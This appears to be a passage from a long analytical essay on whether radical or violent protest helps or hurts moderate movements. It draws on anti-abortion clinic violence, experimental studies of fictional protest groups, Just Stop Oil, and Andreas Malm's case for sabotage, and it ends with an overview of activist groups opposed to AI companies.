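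In April 2026 the Justice Department published an 882-page report that accused its predecessors of using the FACE Act to persecute Christians who opposed abortion. NPR's *Justice Department says Biden DOJ weaponized law to go after anti-abortion activists* (2026) confirmed that the department had fired four prosecutors who worked on such cases. As evidence, the report noted that prosecutors had asked for average sentences of 26.8 months for anti-abortion defendants and 12.3 months for abortion-rights defendants, according to CBS News' *Justice Department releases report accusing Biden-era DOJ of uneven enforcement of FACE*. The gap would be evidence of bias only if the two groups had committed similar offences, and prosecutors had charged few abortion-rights defendants. Stein and Roebuck, in *DOJ accuses Biden administration of weaponizing abortion access law*, point out that judges had declined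 to dismiss the criticised cases and that juries had often convicted.

The Justice Department has since settled with Paul Vaughn, who was prosecuted for taking part in a 2021 blockade in Tennessee. Vaughn announced the settlement in July 2026 (Jensen, 2026, *Pro-life activist convicted of blocking abortion clinic receives DOJ settlement*). His lawyers put it at seven figures (Wadhwani, 2026, *Attorneys for pardoned abortion clinic protester announce 7-figure settlement with DOJ*), although an appeals court had upheld his conviction. The administration has still used the act to sue pro-Palestinian organisations and protesters, but a judge dismissed the case (Singh, October 2, 2026, *US judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit that used abortion clinic access law against*).

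The blockaders recovered much of what they had lost in 1994 because the wider movement was allied with the party in power, an advantage few radical flanks can expect.

### Condemnation and public opinion

The movement's mainstream organisations condemned the murders, and the National Right to Life Committee, its largest lobbying group, did so repeatedly. After the Brookline shootings, Cardinal Bernard Law, the archbishop of Boston, asked Catholics to stop protesting outside clinics. The moderates were also partly separate from the radicals, which should have helped them avoid guilt by association. The sociologist Ziad Munson found in *The Making of Pro-life Activists* (2008) that activists tended to work in one part of the movement, such as lobbying, street protest or help for pregnant women, and rarely moved to another.

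Responses to Gallup's long-running question on abortion show no lasting growth in support for abortion rights after 1993. Abrahms's argument about terrorism would predict such growth, because Americans would have judged the whole anti-abortion movement's aims by the killings. In 1975, about half of Americans wanted abortion legal only under certain circumstances and about a fifth wanted it illegal in all circumstances, and the shares were similar in 2021. The share who wanted it legal under any circumstances fell during the 1990s, from about a third to about a quarter.

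The movement's campaign against a rare late-term procedure that it called "partial-birth abortion", which began in 1995, is a more likely reason for that fall than the murders winning people over. The campaign could also have outweighed a small backlash, which a national trend would not show. But the polls make a large and lasting backlash against the movement's position unlikely.

The anti-abortion movement also did not win a majority for banning abortion. Pequeño notes in *Under Trump, anti-abortion violence is getting a pass* that support for access has slipped slightly since 2024, but most Americans still think abortion should be legal in all or most cases.

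### How the movement won Dobbs

The anti-abortion movement overturned *Roe* mainly by changing who sat on the Supreme Court. It allied itself with the Republican Party, whose 1980 platform supported a constitutional amendment to protect the unborn. At first the alliance produced judges who did not reliably oppose *Roe*. In June 1992, the Court upheld the core of *Roe* in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* by five votes to four, and Republican presidents had appointed all five justices in the majority.

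*Casey* allowed states to restrict abortion more than before, so the movement promoted laws on waiting periods, parental consent and clinic standards. Conservative lawyers also became more careful about whom they recommended as judges. In *Dollars for Life* (2022), Ziegler describes how anti-abortion lawyers fought limits on campaign spending, which helped the movement gain influence over Republican politicians.

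In 2016 Donald Trump promised to appoint judges who opposed abortion, and by the end of 2020 he had appointed three Supreme Court justices. Mississippi had by then banned most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy, which openly conflicted with *Roe*. When the Court ruled on that law, all three justices joined the five-member majority that overturned *Roe*.

### Whether violence helped

The Southern Poverty Law Center's *The Violent History of the Anti-Abortion Movement* calls terror one of the movement's most effective weapons, although it recognises that the movement won its victory in the courts. Attacks frightened staff and closed some clinics, but legislation achieved at least as much. Jacobson and Royer cite studies in which laws requiring parental involvement reduced abortions by 15% to 25% in the states that passed them, compared with a fall of about 8% in a county after an attack.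 In both cases, many patients travelled elsewhere. Since *Dobbs*, state bans have had far larger effects than the attacks did. According to the National Abortion Federation, more than 60 facilities that provided abortions closed in 2023, and almost one in five patients left their home state to get an abortion.

Violence could also have helped the movement indirectly, by making its lobbyists seem reasonable or by pressing politicians to settle with them. The political response gives little support to the second idea. Congress responded to the 1993 shootings by protecting clinics, and it offered moderates no new restrictions on abortion. Terry, who has an interest in praising the blockades, claims that Operation Rescue turned abortion into the leading issue for voters. Even if he is right, the success of the blockades would not show that the murders helped.

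The case that violence hurt the people who blockaded clinics is strong, but the case that it hurt the movement as a whole is much weaker. The second case depends on the killings having delayed the end of *Roe*, and the dates don't fit well. The Court decided *Casey* nine months before Gunn's murder, and Clinton, who later appointed two justices who supported abortion rights, was also elected before it. In November 1994, a few months after Hill's attack in Pensacola, the Republicans won both houses of Congress. The murders may have lost them some votes, but evidently not enough to break their alliance with the movement or deprive it of power.

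The evidence therefore best supports the reading that violence made little difference to *Dobbs*. Seven of the eleven murders took place before 1999, while the decisive appointments came between 2017 and 2020 and depended on a close presidential election and on when justices died or retired. A movement that relies on judges with lifetime appointments can also survive unpopularity better than one that must persuade a legislature every few years, so the lack of visible harm to the anti-abortion movement is weak evidence that violence would not harm another policy campaign.

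The collapse of the blockades might have helped the movement if the blockaders had taken up lobbying instead. Terry described the movement after 1994 as "tame" and "a fundraising machine", which suggests that money and effort did go to lawful work, but a rival's insult is weak evidence of where the money went. Munson found that people rarely moved between parts of the movement, so a large transfer of activists is unlikely, and many of the blockaders probably left activism altogether.

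## Experiments with invented protest groups

A small backlash against anti-abortion violence might not have shown up in Gallup's polls, because other events were moving opinion at the same time. Researchers can test for one directly with an experiment. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) had some Americans read about anti-abortion activists using extreme tactics, such as blocking the entrance to a clinic, and others read about a milder protest. Even conservatives supported the movement less after reading about the extreme protest.

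Experiments with invented protest groups have found that extreme tactics reduce support for the group that uses them. Some experiments also found a small gain in support for a peaceful group in the same movement, but others did not detect one.

### The cost to the group itself

Feinberg and colleagues called a protest extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Many of their examples therefore involved no violence. Dolan (2020) reports in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* that they ran six experiments with 3,399 participants in total. The Washington Examiner's *The Activist’s Dilemma* describes three of the comparisons from an early version of the paper.

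| Movement | Extreme protest | Milder protest |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights | Activists broke into an animal-testing facility and freed the animals | Activists marched peacefully outside |
| Black Lives Matter | Marchers chanted about frying police officers "like bacon" | The article left out the chant |
| Opposition to Donald Trump | Protesters blocked a busy street near one of his rallies | Protesters used moderate tactics |

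In all six experiments, participants supported the movement less when its protest was more extreme. In five of the six, they also supported its central cause less. The exception may have been abortion, since extreme protest is unlikely to change opinion on a long-debated question, according to an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business. That would fit Gallup's nearly flat trend on abortion.

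Liberals, who already agreed with the protesters, also became less supportive of the demonstrators who blocked the street near Trump's rally. Across the whole sample in that experiment, people who read about the blockade reported more support for Trump than they had before (p = 0.018). Support for him hardly changed among those who read about the moderate protest or were in the control group.

Feinberg and colleagues explain the loss of support as a chain of reactions. A reader who thinks that trapping drivers in traffic is immoral feels less emotional connection to the protesters. She then identifies with them less, seeing them less as people like herself, and so is less willing to support them. The answers in the last three experiments fit this sequence. But the researchers randomly assigned only the protest and measured the reactions, so some people may have condemned the tactics because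 they had already turned against the movement.

In a pilot study of 121 activists, by contrast, participants generally thought that extreme tactics would win public support, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use them. Some may have better understood the trade-off between publicity and support. *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same*, Faunalytics' summary for animal advocates, reports that those who believed most strongly in the publicity value of extreme tactics did not expect the tactics to win converts.

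Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that the experiments remove the main advantage of extreme protest, its larger audience, by showing every version to the same number of people. Suppose a march reaches 100,000 people and wins over 2% of them, while a blockade reaches 2 million and wins over 0.5%. The march gains 2,000 supporters and the blockade gains 10,000, even though it persuades a smaller share of its audience. This is a fair criticism of any comparison between extreme and moderate protest. However, a larger audience helps the blockade only if the average person who hears of it becomes more supportive. If the blockade puts off 0.5% of its audience, it loses 10,000 supporters. The rise in support for Trump suggests that some extreme protests do worse than no protest.

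### The gain for a peaceful neighbour

Willer and Feinberg also worked on the study by Simpson and colleagues, which tested how a radical group affects a peaceful group in the same movement. In two online experiments with 2,772 people, each participant read about and rated one group, then did the same for a second. The second group was always moderate and always described in the same way. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and demands separately, which gave four versions of it.

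The first experiment, with 1,116 people, used two invented animal rights groups. Depending on the version, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to the human use of animal products. Its members either marched and held teach-ins, or blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices and threw blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks. In the radical version, some members also advocated violence against farmers. The second group held demonstrations with singing and speeches.

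The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. It either held marches and teach-ins or damaged property and threw stones and bottles at cars. The moderate group lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

| First group's tactics and demands | Support for the animal rights moderates (7-point scale) | Support for the climate moderates (100-point scale) |
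|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate demands | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical tactics, moderate demands | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Moderate tactics, radical demands | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, radical demands | 5.17 | 72.8 |

When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment. Both gains are statistically significant, but each is only about 0.14 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly roughly 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference. Radical tactics also made people slightly more willing to attend the climate moderates' events or sign their petitions.

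Surprisingly, radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderates, even though in the animal rights experiment they reduced support for the first group by 1.9 points, about twice as much as radical tactics did (0.95 points). The moderates therefore do not gain simply because people dislike the first group. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public treats a group's actions as better evidence than its stated aims, but they did not test this.

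Almost all of the gain from radical tactics in the animal rights experiment came when the first group had moderate demands. When its demands were radical, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by only 0.05 points. The difference between these two effects was not quite significant (p = 0.064), and it was much less clear in the climate experiment. This difference could matter because many real radical flanks have both extreme tactics and extreme demands. Still, the moderates did better beside a group with radical tactics and demands than beside a wholly moderate one, by 0.27 points in the animal rights experiment and 4.4 in the climate experiment.

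The moderates fared better alongside a radical group than alongside a second moderate group, which might have competed with them for support. Neither experiment included people who read about the moderate group alone, so the results do not show whether the radical group left the moderates better off than they would have been on their own.

### Contrast and guilt by association

Simpson and colleagues explain the effect as contrast. People who had read about radical tactics rated the climate moderates' tactics as less radical (14.9 versus 19.1 on the 100-point scale), although everyone read the same description of the moderates, and identified with the moderates more. The statistical models fit this explanation, but as in Feinberg and colleagues' work, the researchers measured each step without manipulating it, so support could have come before identification.

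The climate experiment also gave weak evidence of guilt by association, in which people blame moderates for what radicals do. People who had read about radical tactics thought that others would be more supportive of the moderates, which may have raised their own support. After the researchers adjusted for this belief, the remaining effect of the radical tactics on support was negative. Contrast with the radicals may therefore have raised support for the moderates by more than guilt by association lowered it. But people may also assume that others share their views, in which case the adjustment is misleading.

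The gain did not depend on whether people were Republicans, Democrats or independents. Republicans supported the moderates less overall, but they were not noticeably more willing to condemn the whole movement when it also included a violent group.

### How the same tactics can both harm and help

The two papers, which share authors, mostly measure support for different groups, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Feinberg and colleagues asked about the movement whose members had used extreme tactics, while Simpson and colleagues asked mainly about a separate group that had not. In Simpson and colleagues' animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderate group by 0.24.

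Whether that trade-off helps a movement depends on which group needs the support. If the moderates are the ones negotiating with ministers, the radicals' unpopularity may do little harm. The radicals' loss of support matters more if they are the only group most people have heard of, and there may then be no well-known moderate group to benefit.

The papers disagree on whether radical tactics reduce support for the cause itself. Feinberg and colleagues found that they did in five of six experiments, while Simpson and colleagues found no drop in willingness to eat less meat or in support for climate policy. This may be because Simpson and colleagues' participants had also read about a peaceful group, so they could reject the radicals without rejecting the cause. If so, a moderate group may keep radicals from reducing support for the cause, but nobody has tested this by showing people the same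 radical group with and without a moderate one.

### Peaceful, violent and mixed movements

Dasch and colleagues designed their experiments before Simpson and colleagues had published, so the two teams tested the idea independently. Each participant read one invented newspaper article about two groups. In the article, either both groups were peaceful, both were violent, or the larger was peaceful and the smaller violent. This design shows how a peaceful group and a violent one affect each other.

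The first study, with 485 people in Britain, was about a university that had cut the sustainable food at its catered events. The violent groups harassed people who were eating meat or would not sign a petition, and one of their demonstrations injured a security guard. The second study, with 455 Americans, was about fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. The violent groups in this study rioted, burned cars and vandalised the mayor's house.

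| Group rated (support on a 7-point scale) | Beside a peaceful group | Beside a violent group |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful group, food study | 3.36 | 4.12 |
| Violent group, food study | 1.86 | 2.07 |
| Peaceful group, fracking study | 3.56 | 3.83 |
| Violent group, fracking study | 1.91 | 2.70 |

In the food study, the peaceful group had half a standard deviation more support when it appeared alongside a violent group, while the violent group's support was not significantly lower alongside a peaceful one. In the fracking study, by contrast, the peaceful group's gain was not significant, but the violent group had much less support alongside a peaceful group than alongside another violent one.

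The peaceful group in the fracking study did gain significantly among people more sympathetic to environmental causes. Dasch and colleagues take this as a sign that radical flanks mainly affect sympathisers. For the peaceful group, the evidence is thin, because sympathisers' reactions did not differ significantly from other people's (p = 0.107).

Dasch and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may have differed because the fracking article described the groups as a single organisation that had split over tactics. A shared past might make it harder for moderates to benefit from the contrast with radicals. But the studies also differed in country, issue and type of violence, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the split.

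When the researchers adjusted each person's rating of one group for their rating of the other, both the peaceful group's gain and the violent group's loss appeared in both studies. The adjustment probably exaggerates both effects because it no longer compares similar people. Someone who rates a violent group as highly as another person rates a peaceful one is likely to be fonder of activists in general.

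The food study also raises a problem for the contrast explanation. Participants rated the peaceful group as slightly more extreme when it appeared alongside a violent one, but they supported it more. In the fracking study, the violent group's presence made no difference to how extreme the peaceful group seemed. Participants in the food study did identify more with the peaceful group when the violent one was present, as Simpson and colleagues had found, but neither study reproduced the step in which the moderates come to look less radical.

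### An attempted replication

In December 2025, Kane repeated the peaceful and mixed versions of the food study with 127 Americans in *Replication of The Radical Flank*. Support for the peaceful group and identification with it were almost the same in both versions (support differed by 0.03 standard deviations, p = 0.86). The replication appears to be a Stanford student project that Kane published online himself, without peer review.

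| Experiment | People compared | Moderates' gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, food | 319 | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 305 | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Kane, food | 127 | 0.03 (not significant) |

Kane chose his sample size to detect a gain of 0.50. The 95% interval around his result runs from about −0.3 to 0.4, so it counts against a gain that large but is compatible with the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found. A study would need about 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small. Kane's participants were also less conservative than the original British ones, and many seem to have answered the comprehension questions carelessly.

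The average gain across the five estimates, weighted by sample size, is 0.17, or 0.14 without Dasch and colleagues' food study. Averaging such different experiments is crude, but it suggests that 0.50 was unusually high and that the typical gain is small.

### How well the results apply to real protests

The most secure finding is that radical tactics reduce support for the group using them. It appeared in both teams' work and with several movements, including among people who shared the protesters' aims. Dasch and colleagues also cite some evidence from outside the laboratory, a study in which an unexpected riot reduced support for Barcelona's anti-austerity movement. But the experiments took place in democracies. Willer thinks that protesters against a repressive dictatorship might not lose their moral standing, because the public would see them as fighting back against something worse.

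The moderates' gain is less certain outside an experiment. A real news report may mention only the group that threw the stones, and people who have never heard of the moderates can't compare them favorably with that group. Researchers have looked for the same gain around real climate protests, where people choose what news to follow.

The experiments also provide little evidence of how long any effect lasts. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports that initial backlash against disruptive animal rights protests seems to fade, though it is not known how quickly. The moderates' gain might fade too. In addition, people who say they are willing to attend a demonstration may not actually attend.

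No opponent in these stories responded by treating the two groups as one or by arresting everybody. Either response might turn the moderates' small gain into a loss. However, Feinberg and his co-authors caution that violent repression might shift sympathy towards even extreme protesters.

The main limitation of the experiments by Simpson and colleagues and Dasch and colleagues is that nobody died in the protests they invented. A murder might strengthen the contrast between moderates and radicals, or it might make people want nothing to do with anyone in the movement, and experiments with stones and burned cars cannot show which. *Banners, Barricades, and Bombs*, from Harvard's Weatherhead Center, describes an experiment with 2,000 Poles that included a more serious form of violence. People were about 30% less likely to support government negotiations with an organisation that used bombs than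 with one that occupied buildings or public spaces. That result is about the bombers themselves, but moderates who want the same concession could also suffer if the public comes to see granting it as a reward for bombing.

Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates may benefit from "strategically deploying and calling attention to radical flanks". Their results are too weak to support that advice. A moderate organisation that deployed real radicals would also give its opponents good grounds to claim that the two were working together.

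## Just Stop Oil and disruptive climate protest

Social Change Lab knew in advance that Just Stop Oil would block the M25 in November 2022, so it could look outside the laboratory for evidence that radical protest increases support for moderate groups. It linked growing awareness of Just Stop Oil to a small rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Later experiments found that disruptive climate protest makes people think worse of the protesters, but their results differ on whether moderate groups gain support and whether the protesters' preferred policy loses it.

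### The group and its tactics

Just Stop Oil began in 2022 with one main demand, that the British government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. At first it targeted the industry. According to Waging Nonviolence (2023), its members occupied oil depots and blockaded trucks to force concessions. It soon moved its protests to places with more spectators. In October 2022 two members threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in London's National Gallery, and the following July others disrupted Wimbledon and the BBC Proms.

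Many Just Stop Oil members had come from Extinction Rebellion, a larger climate group. Novara Media's *Goodbye to Just Stop Oil. Or Is It?* argues that Extinction Rebellion could turn to less confrontational protest because Just Stop Oil had taken over the riskier work. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion brought 30,000 people to Parliament Square. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that Just Stop Oil received more newspaper coverage than Extinction Rebellion that month, though its largest protests were at least a hundred times smaller.

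Just Stop Oil members blockaded the M25 from 7 to 11 November 2022. They climbed the gantries above the motorway, often only one or two to a gantry, and severely disrupted traffic.

### The surveys before and after

Social Change Lab surveyed 1,741 people on November 4 and reached 1,415 of them again between November 14 and 21. Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden published the results in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. Simpson had also led the experiments on fictional animal rights and climate groups, so the two research teams were not fully independent.

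| Average score | Before | After | Extra change per one-point rise in awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of Just Stop Oil | 2.71 | 2.92 | – |
| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 | +0.14 (p = 0.004) |
| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 | +0.09 (p = 0.007) |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 | −0.05 (p = 0.19) |

The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, which Social Change Lab equates to 1.75 million people. Awareness of Just Stop Oil can account for only part of that rise. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, and each point was associated with 0.09 points more support, which predicts a gain in support of about 0.02 points. The actual gain was 0.06 points. By this rough calculation, the blockade would explain less than one of the 2.6 percentage points.

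Support for climate policy also rose, but the survey provides no evidence that growing awareness of Just Stop Oil caused the rise. *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, the study's questionnaire, lists three policies: an end to exploration for new fossil fuels, an end to new oil and gas licences, and a publicly funded insulation programme. The measure included the group's own demand. Awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with lower policy support among people who identified little with Friends of the Earth, and with higher support among those who identified with it strongly. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared people's overall levels of awareness, but not when they compared changes over the fortnight (p = 0.14), so it is weak evidence that the blockade polarised people.

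Just Stop Oil itself was unpopular. In a survey that Berglund and colleagues commissioned in 2023, 16% of the public had a favourable view of the group, as did 33% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservative voters. A single survey taken months after the M25 blockade cannot show how much of this unpopularity the blockade caused.

### Why a link with awareness is weak evidence

Awareness of Just Stop Oil was not randomly assigned, so something other than the blockade, such as a new colleague who often talks about the climate, may have made some people both more aware of the group and fonder of Friends of the Earth. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if people who were already warming to environmental groups paid more attention to the protest.

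Social Change Lab replies that if general climate news had produced the link, growing awareness should also have been associated with growing support for climate policy, and it was not. This is a reasonable argument against attributing the link to the United Nations climate summit, but it isn't conclusive, because the blockade could have turned some people against climate policy and offset any support the summit generated.

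The survey may have strengthened the contrast by asking about a radical group and a moderate one together, as Social Change Lab acknowledges. It could also have missed part of the effect, because about 87% of people had heard of Just Stop Oil before the blockade, and some of them may have warmed to Friends of the Earth without becoming any more aware of the radicals. A member of the research team wrote in Big Issue that awareness of Just Stop Oil "made people more likely" to support Friends of the Earth, which is a stronger claim than the survey supports.

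### Experiments with news of climate protests

Experiments have since tested disruptive climate protest in several European countries. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* is the most realistic because it used real journalism. She and a collaborator collected mainstream British news articles about disruptive environmental protests from the two years up to October 2025. They picked 100 at random, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen, and compared 2,573 people who had just read one with 649 who had not. The results are preliminary.

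Two studies were done in Germany, where members of Last Generation had been gluing themselves to roads. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) used three versions of a report about climate activists near the transport ministry in Berlin, in which they demonstrated in a park, blocked the street, or blocked the street and faced a driver who tried to pull one of them away. *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* (Saldivia Gonzatti, Schürmann and colleagues, 2026) compared peaceful demonstrations with blockades and attacks on art.

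*Public Support for Pro-environment and Environment-Critical Movements* (De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem, 2025) showed 2,528 people in the Netherlands two scenarios each, in which climate activists or farmers rallied lawfully, blocked a highway or vandalised state property. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint based on 8,001 French people, compared a march, an office occupation, a transport blockade and damage to infrastructure. An Austrian preprint, *They’re going too far*, varied how a moderate group responded to its radicals.

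In the table, a dash marks an outcome with no reported result.

| Experiment | Opinion of the protesters | Opinion of moderate groups | Policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandeweerdt, Britain | – | – | Rose slightly |
| Joly and colleagues, Germany | Fell | No change | No change |
| Saldivia Gonzatti and colleagues, Germany | Fell | – | No change |
| De Kleer and colleagues, Netherlands | Fell | – | – |
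| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, France | Fell | No gain | Fell |
| *They’re going too far*, Austria | – | Rose if they disowned the radicals | – |

Protesters can lose a lot of support when they turn to disruption. On Joly and colleagues' 11-point scale, support for the activists' actions was 8.0 when they stood in the park and 5.9 when they blocked the street. It was 5.6 when a driver intervened aggressively, so the aggression won them no sympathy. Wasow's work on the 1960s had suggested that aggression against protesters might win them sympathy, but Joly and colleagues kept the incident mild for ethical reasons. Their volunteers were also mostly male and more left-wing than the German public. Saldivia Gonzatti and colleagues found that confrontation reduced support for the movement mainly on the left, because few people on the right supported it to begin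 with.

In the Dutch experiment, who was protesting affected support more than whether they blocked a road. Blocking a highway reduced support by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and farmers received 0.12 more support than climate activists for the same actions. On these averages, farmers who blocked a highway would get more support than climate activists who held a lawful rally. De Kleer and colleagues also found that a right-leaning Dutch tabloid wrote much more negatively about climate activists than about farmers.

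### Whether moderate groups gain

The French result is the strongest evidence against a general gain for moderates. If the researchers divided their participants evenly, they had about 1,600 in each condition and would almost certainly have detected a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, the size found in Simpson and colleagues' experiments. Joly and colleagues found no change in feelings towards Fridays for Future, the school strike movement, but they had only about 570 readers for each version, and a study that size would detect such a gain only about half the time.

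The Austrian study, with 1,407 people, suggests one reason for the conflicting results. A moderate group gained from having radicals in its movement when it actively distanced itself from them, but not when it endorsed their actions. Simpson and colleagues had predicted something like this but hadn't tested it. Distancing can't be the whole explanation, since the moderates in their own experiments gained without it. The Austrian study also leaves open what happens when a moderate group says nothing about the radicals.

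### Whether the policy loses support

People who read one of Vandeweerdt's articles were more likely to name the environment as one of the country's top problems, but less likely to call themselves environmentalists. Support for three environmental policies, including phasing out new petrol and diesel vehicles by 2035, rose by 3% from a baseline of 47%. Even if that means three percentage points, a simple comparison between groups of this size has a margin of error of about four points. Vandeweerdt reports that the increase is outside the margin of error, so the analysis presumably adjusted for other differences between people. The gain is too small to rely on before the full paper appears.

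Her earlier study found that support fell for the protesters' specific demand. *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (University of Copenhagen, 2025) reports that participants who read about activists blocking a Danish road to oppose new motorways became more likely to support the motorways. Disruption may therefore make the environment seem more important while reducing support for the measure the activists want, which is a serious drawback for a policy campaign.

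The French participants also became less supportive of measures such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and their support fell more when the protest was more severe. Neither German team found a change in policy support. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two smaller studies of activists who blockaded and spray-painted property, which also found no change. The evidence doesn't support a confident claim that disruption helps or harms climate policy, but it shows that people can dislike the protesters without rejecting their demands.

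### Prison sentences and protest laws

British courts were once lenient with some climate activists. In 2007 six people occupied the smokestack of the Kingsnorth coal plant to shut it down. A jury acquitted them of property damage after they argued they had prevented greater damage elsewhere, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Why Don’t More Climate Activists Turn to Sabotage?* (2025). But in July 2024 a judge sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison for their part in the M25 blockade and called them "fanatics". The Court of Appeal later shortened the sentences, and Just Stop Oil reports that some other M25 defendants avoided prison.

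Parliament also passed laws in 2022 and 2023 that gave the police and courts more power over protest. Just Stop Oil cannot have prompted the first, because the bill was already before Parliament when the group appeared. In February 2022, 63% of the public supported the bill's provisions against tactics such as road-blocking. But ministers cited Just Stop Oil to justify the new restrictions, and police used them mainly against the group. Berglund and colleagues argue that blaming protesters for their own repression would be unfair. Their argument concerns moral responsibility, but campaigners also need to know whether a tactic makes repression more likely. Berglund and colleagues accept that Just Stop Oil may have contributed to laws that now also restrict other movements.

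The group's reputation may have made the public more willing to punish its activists. In a 2023 poll, only 29% of people chose prison as the right penalty for nonviolent disruption such as blocking a road. In a 2024 poll, a majority approved of the sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists. The polls asked different questions a year apart, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The dispute over the licence ban

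In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its disruptive protests, claiming it had won its demand. Its last action was on April 26. The Labour Party had opposed new North Sea licences before it won the 2024 election, and Berglund and colleagues report that it kept this policy in government.

The best evidence for Just Stop Oil's influence is that newspapers wrote more about oil and gas licences when they wrote more about the group. Articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge in coverage of the group. But the government announced a new round of licences on July 31, which would have produced many articles in August anyway. Much of the coverage of Just Stop Oil also left out its cause. Only 14% of articles about the group mentioned licences, and the share that quoted activists roughly halved between April 2022 and June 2023.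 In a small, unrepresentative survey in July 2023, 83% of respondents had heard of the group, but only 17 out of 250 could describe its demand accurately.

Public opinion moved against the group's demand while the group was most prominent. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it, but by July more opposed it. The change came mainly from Conservative voters. Conservative ministers were defending new licences on energy security grounds, and one called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". By February 2025 supporters of a ban again outnumbered opponents.

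Berglund and colleagues attribute the temporary shift to the government's arguments rather than to Just Stop Oil, because so few people knew what the group wanted. But the group may still have contributed, since voters can turn against a policy that ministers have associated with Just Stop Oil without knowing what the group demands. Two of the three researchers disclose that they have belonged to other climate groups that use civil disobedience, but their conclusion is cautious. They say it is impossible to know whether any party would have taken a different position without Just Stop Oil.

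Labour's leaders called Just Stop Oil "pathetic" while promising much of what it wanted. This is consistent with a positive radical flank effect, in which politicians adopt a demand but keep their distance from its loudest advocates. But Labour would also have behaved this way if it had chosen the policy for its own reasons and found the protesters embarrassing.

### Malm's case for sabotage

Andreas Malm, a professor of human ecology at Lund University in Sweden, wants a radical flank that goes much further than Just Stop Oil did. Waging Nonviolence reports that the group engaged with his 2021 book *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*. Malm argues that decades of lawful campaigning have failed to stop investment in fossil fuels. He points out that the movements climate activists admire, including those for women's suffrage and against apartheid, had flanks that destroyed property. He thinks Extinction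 Rebellion misread this history when it relied on Chenoweth's 3.5% rule. Malm rejects violence against people, but in his view sabotage could make new fossil fuel projects too risky for investors and push governments to settle with the moderates.

The research on Just Stop Oil and road blockades concerns nonviolent disruption, so it does not test Malm's claim. The French and Dutch experiments come a little closer because they included property damage. In the Dutch experiment, vandalising state property reduced support for the protesters by 0.15 points, about twice as much as blocking a highway did. In the French experiment, property damage was among the tactics that reduced support for climate policy without helping the moderates. Sabotage would therefore probably be unpopular, but Malm's argument depends more on pressure than on popularity, and a survey can't show whether sabotage would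 lead an investor to cancel a pipeline.

His critics doubt that the pressure would work. Ryan Gunderson and William Charles, whom the Carnegie Endowment quotes, expect property destruction to reduce public support and almost certainly to increase state repression, in a fight that activists would probably lose. The Carnegie Endowment adds that saboteurs would have to act on an enormous scale to raise the cost of fossil fuels noticeably, because so many businesses and households depend on these fuels. The attacks on American abortion clinics had a similar problem, since most patients found another clinic, just as oil buyers can usually find another supplier.

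Kevin Young, a scholar of social movements, replies that a movement can win by putting direct pressure on the few people who control energy investment. The Carnegie Endowment compares this idea to the 1936–37 General Motors strike, in which workers stopped production across the company by occupying a few essential factories. The comparison supports disrupting key facilities better than it supports destroying them, because the strikers' power came from occupying the factories.

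Even successful sabotage could raise energy prices, and price rises have already provoked protests against climate policy. Climate policy also has to last for decades. If saboteurs forced a government to close its coal plants, voters angry about their bills could elect another government that reopened the plants.

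## Protest and violence against AI companies, 2024–2026

The groups that campaign against AI companies have used much milder tactics than the sabotage Malm recommends. Some lobby legislators, some hold lawful protests, and the most radical have blocked office doors. PauseAI and Stop AI still had to respond to the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026, because the man accused of it had used their online forums. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. The attack took up their leaders' time and worried some of their activists. Its effect on support for AI regulation is much harder to establish, because much else happened to AI companies in the same months.

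### Lobbyists, marchers and blockaders

| Group | Main tactics | Attitude to illegal protest |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Lobbying and advertising | Holds no demonstrations |
| PauseAI | Small lawful protests, meetings with legislators | Forbids it |
| Stop AI | Blockades, disruption of events | Accepts it if nobody uses violence |

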